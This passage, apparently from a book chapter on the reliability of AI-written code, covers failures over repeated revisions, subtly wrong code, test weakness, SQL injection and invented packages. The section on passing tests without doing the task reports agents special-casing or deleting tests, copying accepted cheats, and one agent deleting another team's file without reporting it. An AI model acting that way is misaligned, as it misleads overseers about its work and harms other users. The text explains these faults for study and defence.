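On average, the ten agents in the study completed 95 percent of single requests and 51 percent of chains. A large gap is expected because each chain contains twenty requests. If failures were independent, an agent that completed 95 percent of single requests would complete only 36 percent of chains (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The middle column comes closest to the retention calculation, although it also counts failures on the new request itself. Cuadron and Gupta report a failure rate of 3 to 6 percent per request, which gives success rates of 54 to 29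 percent over twenty requests, close to the best and worst figures in the column.

Agents are more likely to fail a request when it builds on earlier failures. GPT-6 Astra completed 94 percent of requests when none of the work they built on was broken, 89 percent with one earlier failure, 78 percent with two and 69 percent with three or more. Hard requests tend to come together, which explains part of the decline, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when agents started from the developers' own code. Agents eventually repaired only 14 to 33 percent of the tests that failed. For nine of the ten models, the most common cause of failure was a change that broke behaviour unrelated to the request.

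When hidden tests had confirmed the earlier work, agents did nearly as well building on their own code as on the developers' code, with a gap of at most 4 points. The chains came from existing projects, often small ones, so the result may not hold for large systems or for code that an agent wrote from scratch.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write a program from scratch and then extend it through three to eight stages. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages in total. GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, passed every test, including those from earlier stages, at 14.8 percent of stages. No agent completed a whole problem without a failure.

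The researchers also measured how the code deteriorated. One measure, erosion, shows how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function f gets a mass:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √lines(f)

Cyclomatic complexity (CC) is roughly the number of decision points in a function plus one. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 12 and 100 lines, and nine functions with a CC of 3 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 120 and the small ones have a combined mass of 108, so erosion is 120 / 228, or about 0.53.

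Erosion averaged 0.68 in agents' programs and 0.34 in 473 human-run open-source projects. It rose in 77 percent of the agents' runs and 53 percent of the human projects. Duplicated code nearly doubled over a run. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages, with almost identical branches for each of seven options. Small command-line programs may concentrate more logic in one function than mature projects do, so the difference in averages is weaker evidence than the difference in growth.

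Simple copying errors probably explain little of this. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models ten consecutive pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting a file and merging it again. Even the strongest models lost about a quarter of the content on average across 52 kinds of document, but 17 of the 19 preserved Python files. The test used short files and complete instructions. Accidental deletions like that of the Yield methods are therefore probably rarer with 2026 models, but unforeseen effects elsewhere in the program remain common.

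### Which remedies work

Developers try to keep long revisions under control with written plans, regression tests, small changes and new sessions. A plan gathers the requirements in one file, which the programmer can correct and the model can reread. Tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro are built around such files. The strongest argument for plans is indirect. In 2025 experiments by Laban and colleagues, models did nearly as well with a complete list of requirements as with the original instruction. Repeating the requirements inside an existing conversation helped less. Across four kinds of task, GPT-4o averaged 59 percent in conversation without repetition, 65 percent when each message repeated all the earlier ones, 77 percent with a full recap at the end, and 91 percent with the list alone.

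Plans that agents write for themselves have worked less well. When Orlanski and colleagues told the agents in *SlopCodeBench* to plan before coding, the first versions were tidier, but the code deteriorated at about the same rate. With planning, GPT-5.5 passed every test at 8.2 percent of stages, compared with 14.8 percent without it. A plan for one stage can't account for what the next will require. Tang and colleagues add that a plan generated from a vague prompt may contain the same misunderstanding as the code, so the developer has to check both.

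Writing requirements that somebody can check may help. Sserunjogi, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes*, examined 265 proposed code changes whose developers had shared their ChatGPT conversations. Prompts that included a way to verify the answer, such as a test or an example of the right output, were the most likely to lead to code that developers used. This is only an association, and developers can adopt code that is wrong.

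The most direct evidence is for regression tests that come from outside the agent. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and allowed it one attempt at a repair. This raised the share of completed chains from 51 to 59 percent. Once an agent had repaired a mistake, the next request failed no more often than on sound code. In a follow-up test of two models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as saying three times that verification had failed. The repairs also raised the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point by 3 to 9 percentage points. The agents' own tests barely reduced mistakes, and models asked to judge finished code were right only 53 percent of the time.

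There is less direct evidence for making small changes. Many of Tufano and colleagues' interviewees break large tasks into steps they can review, but splitting alone gains nothing if halving the size of each change only halves its risk. Twenty exchanges that each have a 0.98 chance of keeping everything intact become forty at 0.99, and the overall chance is still 0.67. The benefit comes from checking after each step, when only a few lines could have caused a fault. A programmer can still give the model the whole list of requirements and ask for only the first item.

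A new session removes abandoned ideas from the conversation, which also helped some models stuck on a single bug, but mistakes in the files remain. Every request in the BOBA chains began in a fresh conversation, and the mistakes persisted because they were in the code. Restarting on the same code without the message about the failure didn't help. If the club's program stores age groups instead of ages, a new session will find the groups and build on them. The programmer has to either return to a version from before that choice or tell the model to replace it, and start the new session with the current list of requirements.

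## Code that runs but does the wrong thing

The code for the second version of the club's age chart passed static checks and ran without an error, but the chart wrongly left out three members. The secretary could notice the gap only by knowing roughly how many members the club has.

### A bill that loses a cent

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that splits a restaurant bill evenly, with all amounts in whole cents. A model replies with a function and a test:

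```
def split_bill(total, people):
    return [total // people] * people

assert split_bill(900, 3) == [300, 300, 300]
```

The operator `//` divides and throws away any remainder, and the rest of the line repeats the share once for each person. The `assert` line stops the program with an error if the two sides differ. The function gets through four of the five levels of checking:

| Level | Result for `split_bill` |
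|---|---|
| 1. It parses | Yes |
| 2. Its names and types resolve | Yes: whole numbers go in and a list of whole numbers comes out |
| 3. It runs without an error | Yes, as long as there is at least one person |
| 4. It passes the tests at hand | Yes: 900 among three gives 300 each |
| 5. It does what the person intended | No: 1,000 among three gives 333 each, or 999 in total |

One more line exposes the fault, because 999 is not 1,000:

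```
assert sum(split_bill(1000, 3)) == 1000
```

The restaurant loses the remainder on every bill, so its accounts will not balance, though no one at the table will complain. When three people split a bill, the remainder is zero, one or two cents. If these are equally common, the average loss is one cent per bill, or $100 over 10,000 bills.

A total picked at random would expose the fault two times out of three. But people usually choose test numbers whose answers they can work out in their heads, and those tend to divide evenly. A model that learned from such tests presumably does the same. Anyone who thinks of the remainder while writing the test would probably have thought of it while writing the function. It is even worse to run the function on 1,000 and record its answer, 333 each, as the expected result, because that test will pass until someone fixes the function.

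Writing out the right answer for 1,000 also takes a decision that nobody has made, because "split evenly" leaves open who pays the extra cent. Checking the sum avoids the decision, since the shares must add up whoever pays. This version gives the extra cents to the first people on the list:

```
def split_bill(total, people):
    share, left_over = divmod(total, people)
    return [share + 1] * left_over + [share] * (people - left_over)
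```

`divmod` returns both the result of the division and the remainder, so the shares of 1,000 are 334, 333 and 333.

Other faults in the same function look quite different:

| What the function does | What happens | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| `return [total // people * people` | Python refuses to start, because a bracket is missing | Fails to parse |
| `return math.split_evenly(total, people)` | The line fails when it runs, because Python has no such function | Fabricated name |
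| `return [total // people] * people` | Runs and loses cents | Subtly wrong |
| Hands out the bill one cent at a time in a long loop | Runs slowly and adds up | Correct but ugly |

A slow loop that charges every customer the right amount is correct, though a reviewer may have good reasons to reject it. Some studies of code quality count ugly code and wrong code together, so their totals are a poor measure of either.

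### What developers blame on AI tools

The most detailed catalogue of such faults is *AI-Generated Code Issues* (November 2026), in which Tufano and colleagues also collected the ChatGPT conversations about receipts and stress markers. Most earlier catalogues came from running models on short exercises. Tufano and colleagues wanted faults that developers had met in real work, so they looked in three places.

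The researchers first searched public GitHub activity from January 2022 to October 2025 for commits (recorded changes to a project) whose messages blamed an AI tool for a mistake, such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". Each message had to mention a correction, a problem, a cause and one of 17 tools, all close together. At least two of them read each of the 914 matches. They discarded 485 false alarms, such as messages that credited a tool with reporting a bug, along with 68 duplicates and 131 commits that had disappeared, leaving 230 confirmed fixes.

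They then collected 6,491 ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared. They removed those with no code, only one exchange or more than 19 exchanges, and searched the rest for apologies by the model. They confirmed an error in the 299 conversations that remained by checking that it was visible in the code. They also interviewed 17 practitioners and three researchers about their experience with AI coding tools.

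| Source | What the researchers read | What they confirmed | New types of issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 914 commits | 230 fixes | 51 |
| Conversations | 1,863 message exchanges | 453 exchanges with an error | 25 |
| Interviews | 20 transcripts | 185 passages about an issue | 11 |

The result is a list of 87 types in eight groups. The largest group is functional correctness, meaning code that doesn't do its job, with 38.8 percent of the confirmed cases and 27 of the types. Errors that a compiler or a similar check can find make up about a quarter of the cases, and code that is hard to read or maintain makes up 11.8 percent. The other groups cover configuration, performance, testing, documentation and user interfaces. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Khomh, 2025) also found that functional bugs were one of the two kinds that earlier studies reported most often.

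Most subtly wrong code would fall within the 38.8 percent, but that group also includes code that stops with an error message, such as the loop over `firstBatch.items` and many calls with wrong parameters. The figure therefore doesn't measure subtly wrong code alone.

#### Missed edge cases

An edge case is an input at the limit of what code has to handle, such as an empty list or a missing value. Tufano and colleagues found 44 instances of generated code that overlooked an edge case. In conversations, the developer typically ran the code, reported an error, and got an apology and an extra check. In commits, the fix was often a single added check. Tufano and colleagues advise developers to look for places where generated code assumes that its input is complete and well formed.

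#### Real functions that don't fit

In 36 cases, the model called a function that exists but does the wrong job, and in another 32 it called the right function with the wrong parameters. A developer on the TypeAgent project had to replace a call to `selectRelevantChunks()` with one to `selectChunks()`. In the commit message, the developer blamed Copilot "and my poor review skills", having noticed that something was wrong with the call but thought it was a type problem.

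In another case, a program was supposed to react to the Caps Lock key, and ChatGPT wrote `keyboard.is_pressed(20)`. In the library the program used, 20 means the T key. Windows has a separate numbering in which 20 means Caps Lock, so the model may have mixed up the two. A check that the function exists and accepts a number would not catch the error.

#### An invented checksum

Copilot updated a build script from version 3.5.1 to version 3.5.2 of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The script also contained a checksum, a string computed from a file's contents, which it used to check that nobody had altered the download. Copilot replaced the checksum with an invented one, so the script would have downloaded the right version and then rejected it.

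A checksum is even more arbitrary than a parameter name. Nobody can guess the new one from the old one or the version number, so a model cannot get it right without the file or the release page. Tufano and colleagues recommend checking by hand any value that the surrounding code does not determine, including web addresses and access tokens. The wrong checksum was at least a safe mistake, because the script would have stopped with an error. In a polling program, a developer fixed a fault that raised no error, writing that Copilot's code "was sorting poll options alphabetically for no reason".

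### Which errors get into the project

The commits and the conversations contain quite different mistakes. The commits show errors that developers had already added to a project, while the conversations mostly show errors that developers noticed before adding the code.

| Kind of error | In 230 commits | In 453 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong algorithm or overall strategy | 7 | 54 |
| Missed edge case | 13 | 25 |
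| Wrong parameters | 16 | 12 |
| Wrong condition | 11 | 4 |
| Missing error handling | 12 | 1 |
| Wrong arithmetic | 7 | 1 |

Tufano and colleagues explain the 54 and the 7 by saying that developers seldom commit code whose whole approach is visibly wrong. If so, a study that counts only commits will underestimate how often models choose a bad approach. Nine of the 20 interviewees mentioned such errors.

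The lower rows suggest the opposite problem. Mistakes in a single condition or calculation, like the lost cent, turned up more often in commits than in conversations, even though there were half as many commits. They are probably easy to miss on a first run.

Another possible explanation is that the tools differed. In many of the commits, developers blamed Copilot, which for years mainly completed lines, and a tool that writes one line at a time is unlikely to introduce a bad algorithm. All the conversations were with ChatGPT, which writes whole solutions. A single persistent error can also take up several exchanges, so the 54 exchanges may involve fewer than 54 separate errors.

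*Between the Commits* (2026) supports the point about commits with session records from a codebase written entirely by Claude. The records include mistakes that Claude corrected before committing anything, which do not appear in the commit history. Claude made such a mistake on 15 of the 105 occasions when it wrote code (14.3 percent). Eight of the mistakes were in the tests and four were in the code. In the other three cases, Claude changed the code correctly but did not update the tests.

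Tufano and colleagues started from code that somebody had already called faulty, so their data cannot show what share of AI-written code has a given fault. The commits end in October 2025, because the archive they used stopped providing the necessary details the next month, and the models that wrote the code are older still. The sample also leaves out bugs that developers fixed without comment or never found, and subtly wrong code is the kind most likely to go unfound. The labels are rough too, since two researchers gave the same commit exactly the same labels in only 40 percent of cases before discussion.

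The researchers could identify a cause for some of the issues, tracing 116 to the model and 70 to the request. Incomplete requirements accounted for 43 of those 70. Every interviewee admitted that their own prompts had caused some of their problems. This can easily happen, as with the request to "split evenly."

### How much a passing test suite proves

Researchers realised early that benchmark tests were too weak. In 2023, the EvalPlus project gave HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, about 80 times as many tests, and the models' scores fell. Those models are long out of date, but even a much larger test suite leaves most inputs unchecked.

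*SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes two ways a test suite can miss a fault. A coverage gap means that no test runs the faulty lines. A semantic blind spot means that the tests run those lines but don't check the property that matters. The fault in the bill function falls in a blind spot. The test with 900 runs the function's only line, so a coverage tool would report 100 percent.

#### Searching for a counterexample

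*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the patches that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Claude had passed the hidden tests on 85.0 percent of the tasks. Other language models then looked for inputs on which its patches behaved differently from the official ones, and wrote new tests. A test counted only if the official patch passed it and Claude's failed. Nearly a third of the patches that had passed every hidden test failed a new one, which reduced the share of tasks solved to 58.2 percent.

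Not every such difference is a mistake. If the official `split_bill` gives the extra cent to the first person and the model's version gives it to the last, a test of the exact shares would distinguish them, although both are right. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that the correctness of many suspicious patches was uncertain because the bug reports lacked enough detail. The same ambiguity can make a test suite too strict. OpenAI notes that tests taken from real projects were written to check one specific change, not every acceptable solution. The 58.2 percent is therefore probably too low an estimate of correct patches, and the 85.0 percent is too high.

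Ma and colleagues also tried a stronger method than testing. A formal specification states the intended behaviour in a mathematical language, and a program called a verifier then checks a proof that the code meets it on every input that it covers. A specification for the bill, where s₁ to sₙ are the shares of n people, could have two parts:

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = total

max(s) − min(s) ≤ 1

The original function fails the first part of the specification. A proof shows only that code meets its specification, so if somebody had written only the second part, a verifier would have approved the function, because shares of 333, 333 and 333 are equal.

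Writing a correct specification turned out to be the difficulty. When Claude Opus 4.8 was given one, it solved 95.1 percent of the tasks on average, compared with 88.2 percent when it was told only which code to change. When it had to write its own specification, its score stayed between 83.8 and 85.6 percent, no better than without one. Auditors accepted only 56 percent of the specifications it wrote. Most of the rejected ones were accurate about the functions they covered but left out others that the repair needed.

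A carefully structured specification in plain English did not have the same effect. With one, the model passed the hidden tests on 97.8 percent of the tasks, but only 80.0 percent passed the audit.

#### Would the maintainers accept it?

Maintainers, the people responsible for a project, judge code by more than its behaviour. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. An earlier, similar METR study used its own staff as reviewers and covered one model and 18 tasks.

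Because reviewers disagree, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68 percent of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34 percent acceptance rate, for example, scored 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automated ones, and METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

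Maintainers rejected some of the passing patches because they broke other code or failed to solve the problem, and others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. The second group belongs in the "correct but ugly" row of the bill table, so the result doesn't mean that half of the passing patches were wrong. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors can respond to review comments and try again. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model it tested dates from 2025, and newer ones may do better, though none has reached 50 percent on the larger tasks of *FrontierCode 2.0*, which sets a similar standard.

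### Passing the tests without doing the task

So far the code failed its purpose by accident. Test gaming means making the tests pass without solving the task they were written to check. Given the test with 1,000, a model could repair `split_bill` like this:

```
def split_bill(total, people):
    if total == 1000 and people == 3:
        return [334, 333, 333]
    return [total // people] * people
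```

Both tests now pass, but a bill of 1,001 still loses two cents. Deleting the test or changing its expected answer would also have removed the failure. Researchers usually use the broader term reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

The term comes from a stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. If a test suite determines the reward, a change that passes the tests without solving the task gets the same reward as one that solves it, so training can reinforce such changes.

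The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports how often agents cheated on "ordinary tasks" for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds the figures for the Claude models and Grok.

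| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between models are large enough to matter when choosing one. But the rates cover more than test gaming, because Gray Swan also counts agents that cross a boundary or reach a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

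The rates also depend on the situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated, and 34 percent still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Projects in which several agents read one another's work may therefore have more cheating than the tracker's figures suggest.

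Some forms of gaming are easy to prevent. A programmer can keep a few tests where the agent cannot read them, and start a review with any changes the agent made to the test files. Tests with random inputs are hard to game with a special case. If a test draws five random totals and checks that three people's shares add up to each total, the faulty function passes only when all five totals divide evenly by three. The chance of that is (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4 percent.

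### Whether people make the same mistakes

Programmers wrote code that lost cents to integer division long before language models existed, so a list of faults in AI-written code doesn't show that AI tools make software worse. To find out whether they do, researchers need to compare AI-written code with code that people wrote.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compares 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, matched by project and period, all from well-known Python projects. It measures how often pull requests in each group introduced bugs that somebody later had to fix. The agents' rates were similar to the human ones or lower, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The data end in November 2025.

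*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) covers far more projects with a cruder measure. For each bug fix by a person, the researchers checked whether the previous change to the same file came from an AI tool, and then calculated

ratio = AI's share of the changes just before bug fixes / AI's share of all changes

The analysis compared each agent's share of the commits made just before a bug fix with its share of all commits. An agent that wrote 20 percent of a project's commits but only 15 percent of those just before a bug fix would have a ratio of 0.75. The ratio was below 1 for all three agents, so their commits came before bug fixes less often than their share of all commits would predict. Developers also undid Claude Code's commits 32 percent less often than human ones.

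These results are evidence against the idea that agents introduce more bugs per change, but they aren't conclusive. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents mostly received repetitive, well-defined tasks, which leave less room for error. Reviewers had also rejected more than a fifth of the agents' pull requests before the comparison began. Both studies count only bugs that somebody found and fixed, so if subtle faults in AI-written code take longer to find, its measured bug rate will be too low.

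Other measures give less favourable results. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compared code that was probably AI-written with similar human code and found that commits involving AI needed more follow-up changes, though some of those changes may have been improvements rather than repairs. Liu (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, used automatic checks to trace problems that AI tools had introduced in 6,299 projects and found that 22.7 percent of the problems were still in the latest version.

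Automatic checks can compare large amounts of code, but they would not have caught the missing cent, and their totals depend heavily on what they count. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), human-written Python code had 429,247 findings, more than ChatGPT's. Leaving out one recurring group of findings cut the human total to about 227,000, roughly the same as ChatGPT's.

Even if the rate of subtle bugs per change stays the same, a developer who uses an agent to merge twice as many changes will merge twice as many bugs, and the same number of reviewers will have to find them.

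AI and human mistakes may also differ in kind. Eight of Tufano and colleagues' 20 interviewees said that many faults in AI-written code resemble human ones, and three compared them to the work of junior developers. Nearly all of them also knew of faults peculiar to AI. In the OpenSSL update, for example, a person in a hurry might have forgotten to change the checksum, but would be unlikely to type in 64 plausible characters that match no file.

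## Faults an attacker can use: vulnerable code and invented packages

Anyone who adds up the shares from `split_bill` can catch the lost cent. A security fault, or vulnerability, is usually harder to notice because the code works when used as intended and fails only on input designed to break it. Tests of what a program should do rarely include such input, so they pass.

### A search box that gives away every phone number

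Suppose the club's website has a page where volunteers type a member's surname and get a phone number. The numbers are in a database, which takes commands in a language called SQL. A model might write this:

```
query = "SELECT phone FROM members WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'"
rows = db.execute(query)
```

The first line joins three pieces of text into one command. For Smith, the command ends in `surname = 'Smith'`, and the database returns Smith's number. But the database receives a single string, with nothing to mark which part the programmer wrote and which part the visitor typed. If a visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the command asks for every member whose surname is empty or for whom 1 equals 1, which is everybody. This attack is called SQL injection, and the remedy is as short as the mistake:

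```
rows = db.execute("SELECT phone FROM members WHERE surname = ?", (surname,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder. The program now sends the command and the surname to the database separately, so the database treats whatever the visitor typed as a surname.

| What the visitor types | Joined string | Placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| `Smith` | Smith's number | Smith's number |
| `O'Brien` | An error, because the apostrophe ends the text early | O'Brien's number |
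| `' OR '1'='1` | Every member's number | Nothing, because nobody has that surname |

A test with the name Smith passes for both versions. The apostrophe in a member's name like O'Brien might expose the fault by accident, but routine inputs don't reveal most vulnerabilities.

### The first measurements

Public code contains many database queries built by joining strings, and a model trained on it learns to write them. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) wrote 89 unfinished programs in which an obvious solution could contain a known weakness, and had GitHub Copilot complete them. About 40 percent of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. That figure applies to situations where mistakes are likely, not to code in general. The researchers checked each program only for the weakness it was meant to provoke, and did not check whether the program worked. A 2023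 replication found that the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.54 to 27.25 percent, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024).

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, studied how people code with an assistant, rather than the assistant's suggestions alone. They gave 47 participants five short tasks, such as encrypting a text or adding a row to a database. All of them could search the web, and 33 also had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model. Those with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often on four of the five tasks, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

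The finding about confidence became better known, because people who believe their code is safe have little reason to check it. But the control group was small, and 85 percent of the participants were students. Another experiment from those years, on code in C, found that people with an assistant produced only 10 percent more security bugs. Perry and colleagues also found that participants who spelled out the task and supplied function declarations got more secure code. Codex is long obsolete, so neither early study is strong evidence about the code that current models write.

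### Scoring the same code twice

A program that does nothing has no vulnerabilities, so a security score means little unless the code also works. Newer benchmarks test each program once with ordinary inputs and once with an attack.

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, did this for 32 models from seven developers. They used CWEval, whose 119 tasks each ask for one function in C, C++, Go, JavaScript or Python and never mention security. Each model wrote 100 programs per task. Suppose that *p* of the 100 programs work. The chance that at least one of *k* programs drawn at random works is

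func@k = 1 − C(100 − p, k) / C(100, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Putting in the number of programs that both work and withstand the attack gives a second score, func-sec@k. The researchers averaged both scores over all tasks and subtracted:

gap(k) = func@k − func-sec@k

If 80 of the 100 programs work and 20 of those are also secure, the gap for a single attempt is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. For fifty attempts the gap is practically zero, because at least one will almost certainly work and be secure. However, a programmer would need a security test to tell which one.

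For a single attempt, the gap between the share of programs that worked and the share that were also secure fell from 0.30 for GPT-4o to 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in eight of the newer model's programs therefore worked but was insecure. Among Google's models, the share of working programs rose from 0.69 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.94 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the share that were also secure rose by about as much. The gap was still 0.28, so about 30 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's working programs were insecure.

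Every developer's newest large model wrote more secure working code than its first one in the study, but a single upgrade could make security worse. GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses that caused the most trouble. In the nine comparisons where a developer's small and large models differed significantly, the small model had the wider gap in eight.

Nearly all the models failed on log injection. A program that writes a visitor's message into its log should first remove line breaks, or the visitor can add a line that looks like a genuine entry. GPT-5 and its successors did somewhat better on a related fault in web headers, which is also prevented by removing line breaks, so the failures on log injection are probably not due to a lack of general ability.

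The design of the library strongly affected how often the code was insecure. Web services often identify users by a signed token, and code that accepts any signing method is vulnerable. In Go, 73 percent of the working programs for this task were insecure, compared with 4 percent in Python, where the library requires the programmer to name the method before it reads a token. On another task, the prompt imported an unsafe loader for data files, and about four in five Python programs used it. Because models tend to use what the prompt supplies, a programmer can put the safe function there instead.

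The tasks are short, isolated functions, and the results for some weaknesses come from only one or two of them. The newest model in the study dates from August 2026. Santos de Moura and colleagues left out Claude because an earlier study had covered it.

### Agents and whole applications

An agent working in a large project has more opportunity to write secure code, since it can read how the existing code guards against attacks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, collected 186 features from open-source Python projects whose developers had first written them with a vulnerability and later fixed it. They removed each feature and asked agents to rewrite it from a description of what it should do. Of the combinations tested, Claude 4 Sonnet in the tool SWE-agent produced working code most often, for 57.0 percent of the tasks, but its code was both working and secure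 for 11.8 percent.

In one task, the agent had to write the function that checks passwords in the web framework Django. A safe version takes about the same time whether or not an account has a usable password. The agent's version returned immediately for accounts without one, so an attacker could measure response times to work out which usernames exist.

These features were all chosen because human developers had first written them insecurely, so the original code would have scored zero for security. The results show that agents make the same kinds of mistakes, but not that they make them more often than people do. The models tested were from 2025, but Compagna (2026), in *Recall, Not Reasoning*, reports that agents with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, still did far worse on security than on function in June 2026. He also found that some high scores came from agents that remembered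 the original repair or found it in their workspace. His employer, Endor Labs, sells security tools, so its figures carry less weight than the academic ones.

Telling a model to mind security helps, at some cost. When Zhao and colleagues had the agent list the likely weaknesses before it started, the share of working, secure solutions rose from 11.8 to 14.5 percent, but the share that worked at all fell from 57.0 to 50.0 percent. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) gives results for one model on BaxBench, a set of 392 web-server tasks, with a larger gain:

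| What the prompt says about security | Programs that work | Programs that work and withstand attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 338 | 220 |
| A general reminder to follow good practice | 332 | 259 |
| The specific weaknesses to avoid | 317 | 269 |

Few people can use the last row, because it requires knowing the weakness in advance.

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, searched GitHub for applications in which Claude Code or Lovable, a platform that builds web applications from descriptions, had written at least 90 percent of the code. They audited 200 randomly chosen web applications from those that were online. They found vulnerabilities in 182 of them, 1,186 in total, and rated about two thirds of these vulnerabilities as high or critical.

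One application let in anyone who typed a registered email address. According to a comment in the code, the password check would follow once the database had a password field, but the check was never added. More often, the agent missed a requirement that nobody had stated, such as checking on the server whether a user may see a record. Such omissions accounted for 55.5 percent of the vulnerabilities.

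The audit had no comparison group of similar applications written by people. Half of the projects in the larger collection had about eight days or less between their first and last recorded changes, and hurried human projects would probably have done badly too. The result is still a good reason not to put an unreviewed application online with other people's data in it.

### Security over repeated revision

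Code that starts out secure can become vulnerable as a model revises it. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) had GPT-4o revise ten C and Java programs that had no vulnerabilities. It revised each program ten times in a row for each of four kinds of request, with nobody checking in between. Critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6 percent after five rounds. Requests for new features produced the most vulnerabilities in total, 158, and requests for better security still produced 38, the fewest.

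In one series of requests to make a memory function faster, GPT-4o removed a size check in the first round. By the tenth, its code was complicated enough to risk overwriting other data.

In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with newer models, using 24 short programs and ten rounds of revision. They checked the programs with Semgrep, which scans code for known insecure patterns. By its count, 10.5 percent of the revision series with GPT-5 Nano ended with more serious vulnerabilities than they started with, compared with 6.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3.

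Scanning after every round and rejecting any revision that added a vulnerability clearly did not solve the problem. With GPT-5 Nano, this brought the scanner's figure down to zero, but when Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the same code, it found more security weaknesses at the end than at the start in 20.8 percent of the series, compared with 12.5 percent without scanning. That difference is about eight series out of 96 and could be chance.

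For example, a model asked to simplify some code deleted a function that checked users' input before it reached the database. The queries still used placeholders, so the scanner, which looks for known insecure patterns and not for missing checks, reported nothing.

Chen and colleagues then built a system that lists a program's safeguards and rejects any revision that removes one. Weaknesses increased in only 2.1 percent of the series, but the system completed just 77 percent of the requested changes. The first figure depends on the judgement of a model acting as reviewer, and both come from small programs. A programmer without such a system can look for removed safeguards by reading what a revision deletes as carefully as what it adds.

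### Package registries and slopsquatting

Besides writing vulnerable code, a model can lead a programmer to install harmful code written by someone else.

Programmers get most libraries as packages from a public registry. In July 2026, Python's main registry, PyPI, listed about 857,000 package names, and JavaScript's, npm, listed about 4.2 million. A command such as `pip install numpy` downloads and installs the package with that name. Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Importing Phantoms* that the registries let almost anybody claim an available name. Neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload.

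Attackers have long exploited this openness by registering misspellings of popular packages. In slopsquatting, they instead register package names that language models tend to invent, upload malicious code, and wait for someone to install the package on a model's advice. The code then runs on that person's computer and can access whatever they can, such as passwords and company files.

An invented function name normally causes an error as soon as the line runs, but an invented package name causes one only until someone registers it. If an attacker registers it, the installation succeeds, and a programmer may take that as proof that the model was right.

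### How often models invent packages

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often five models invent package names. He reused nearly 40,000 programming questions from Spracklen and colleagues' study of 2024 models. About half came from Stack Overflow, and language models had written the rest. The models answered in April 2026, and in November he looked up every suspicious package name in the live registries, using two methods on each of two days.

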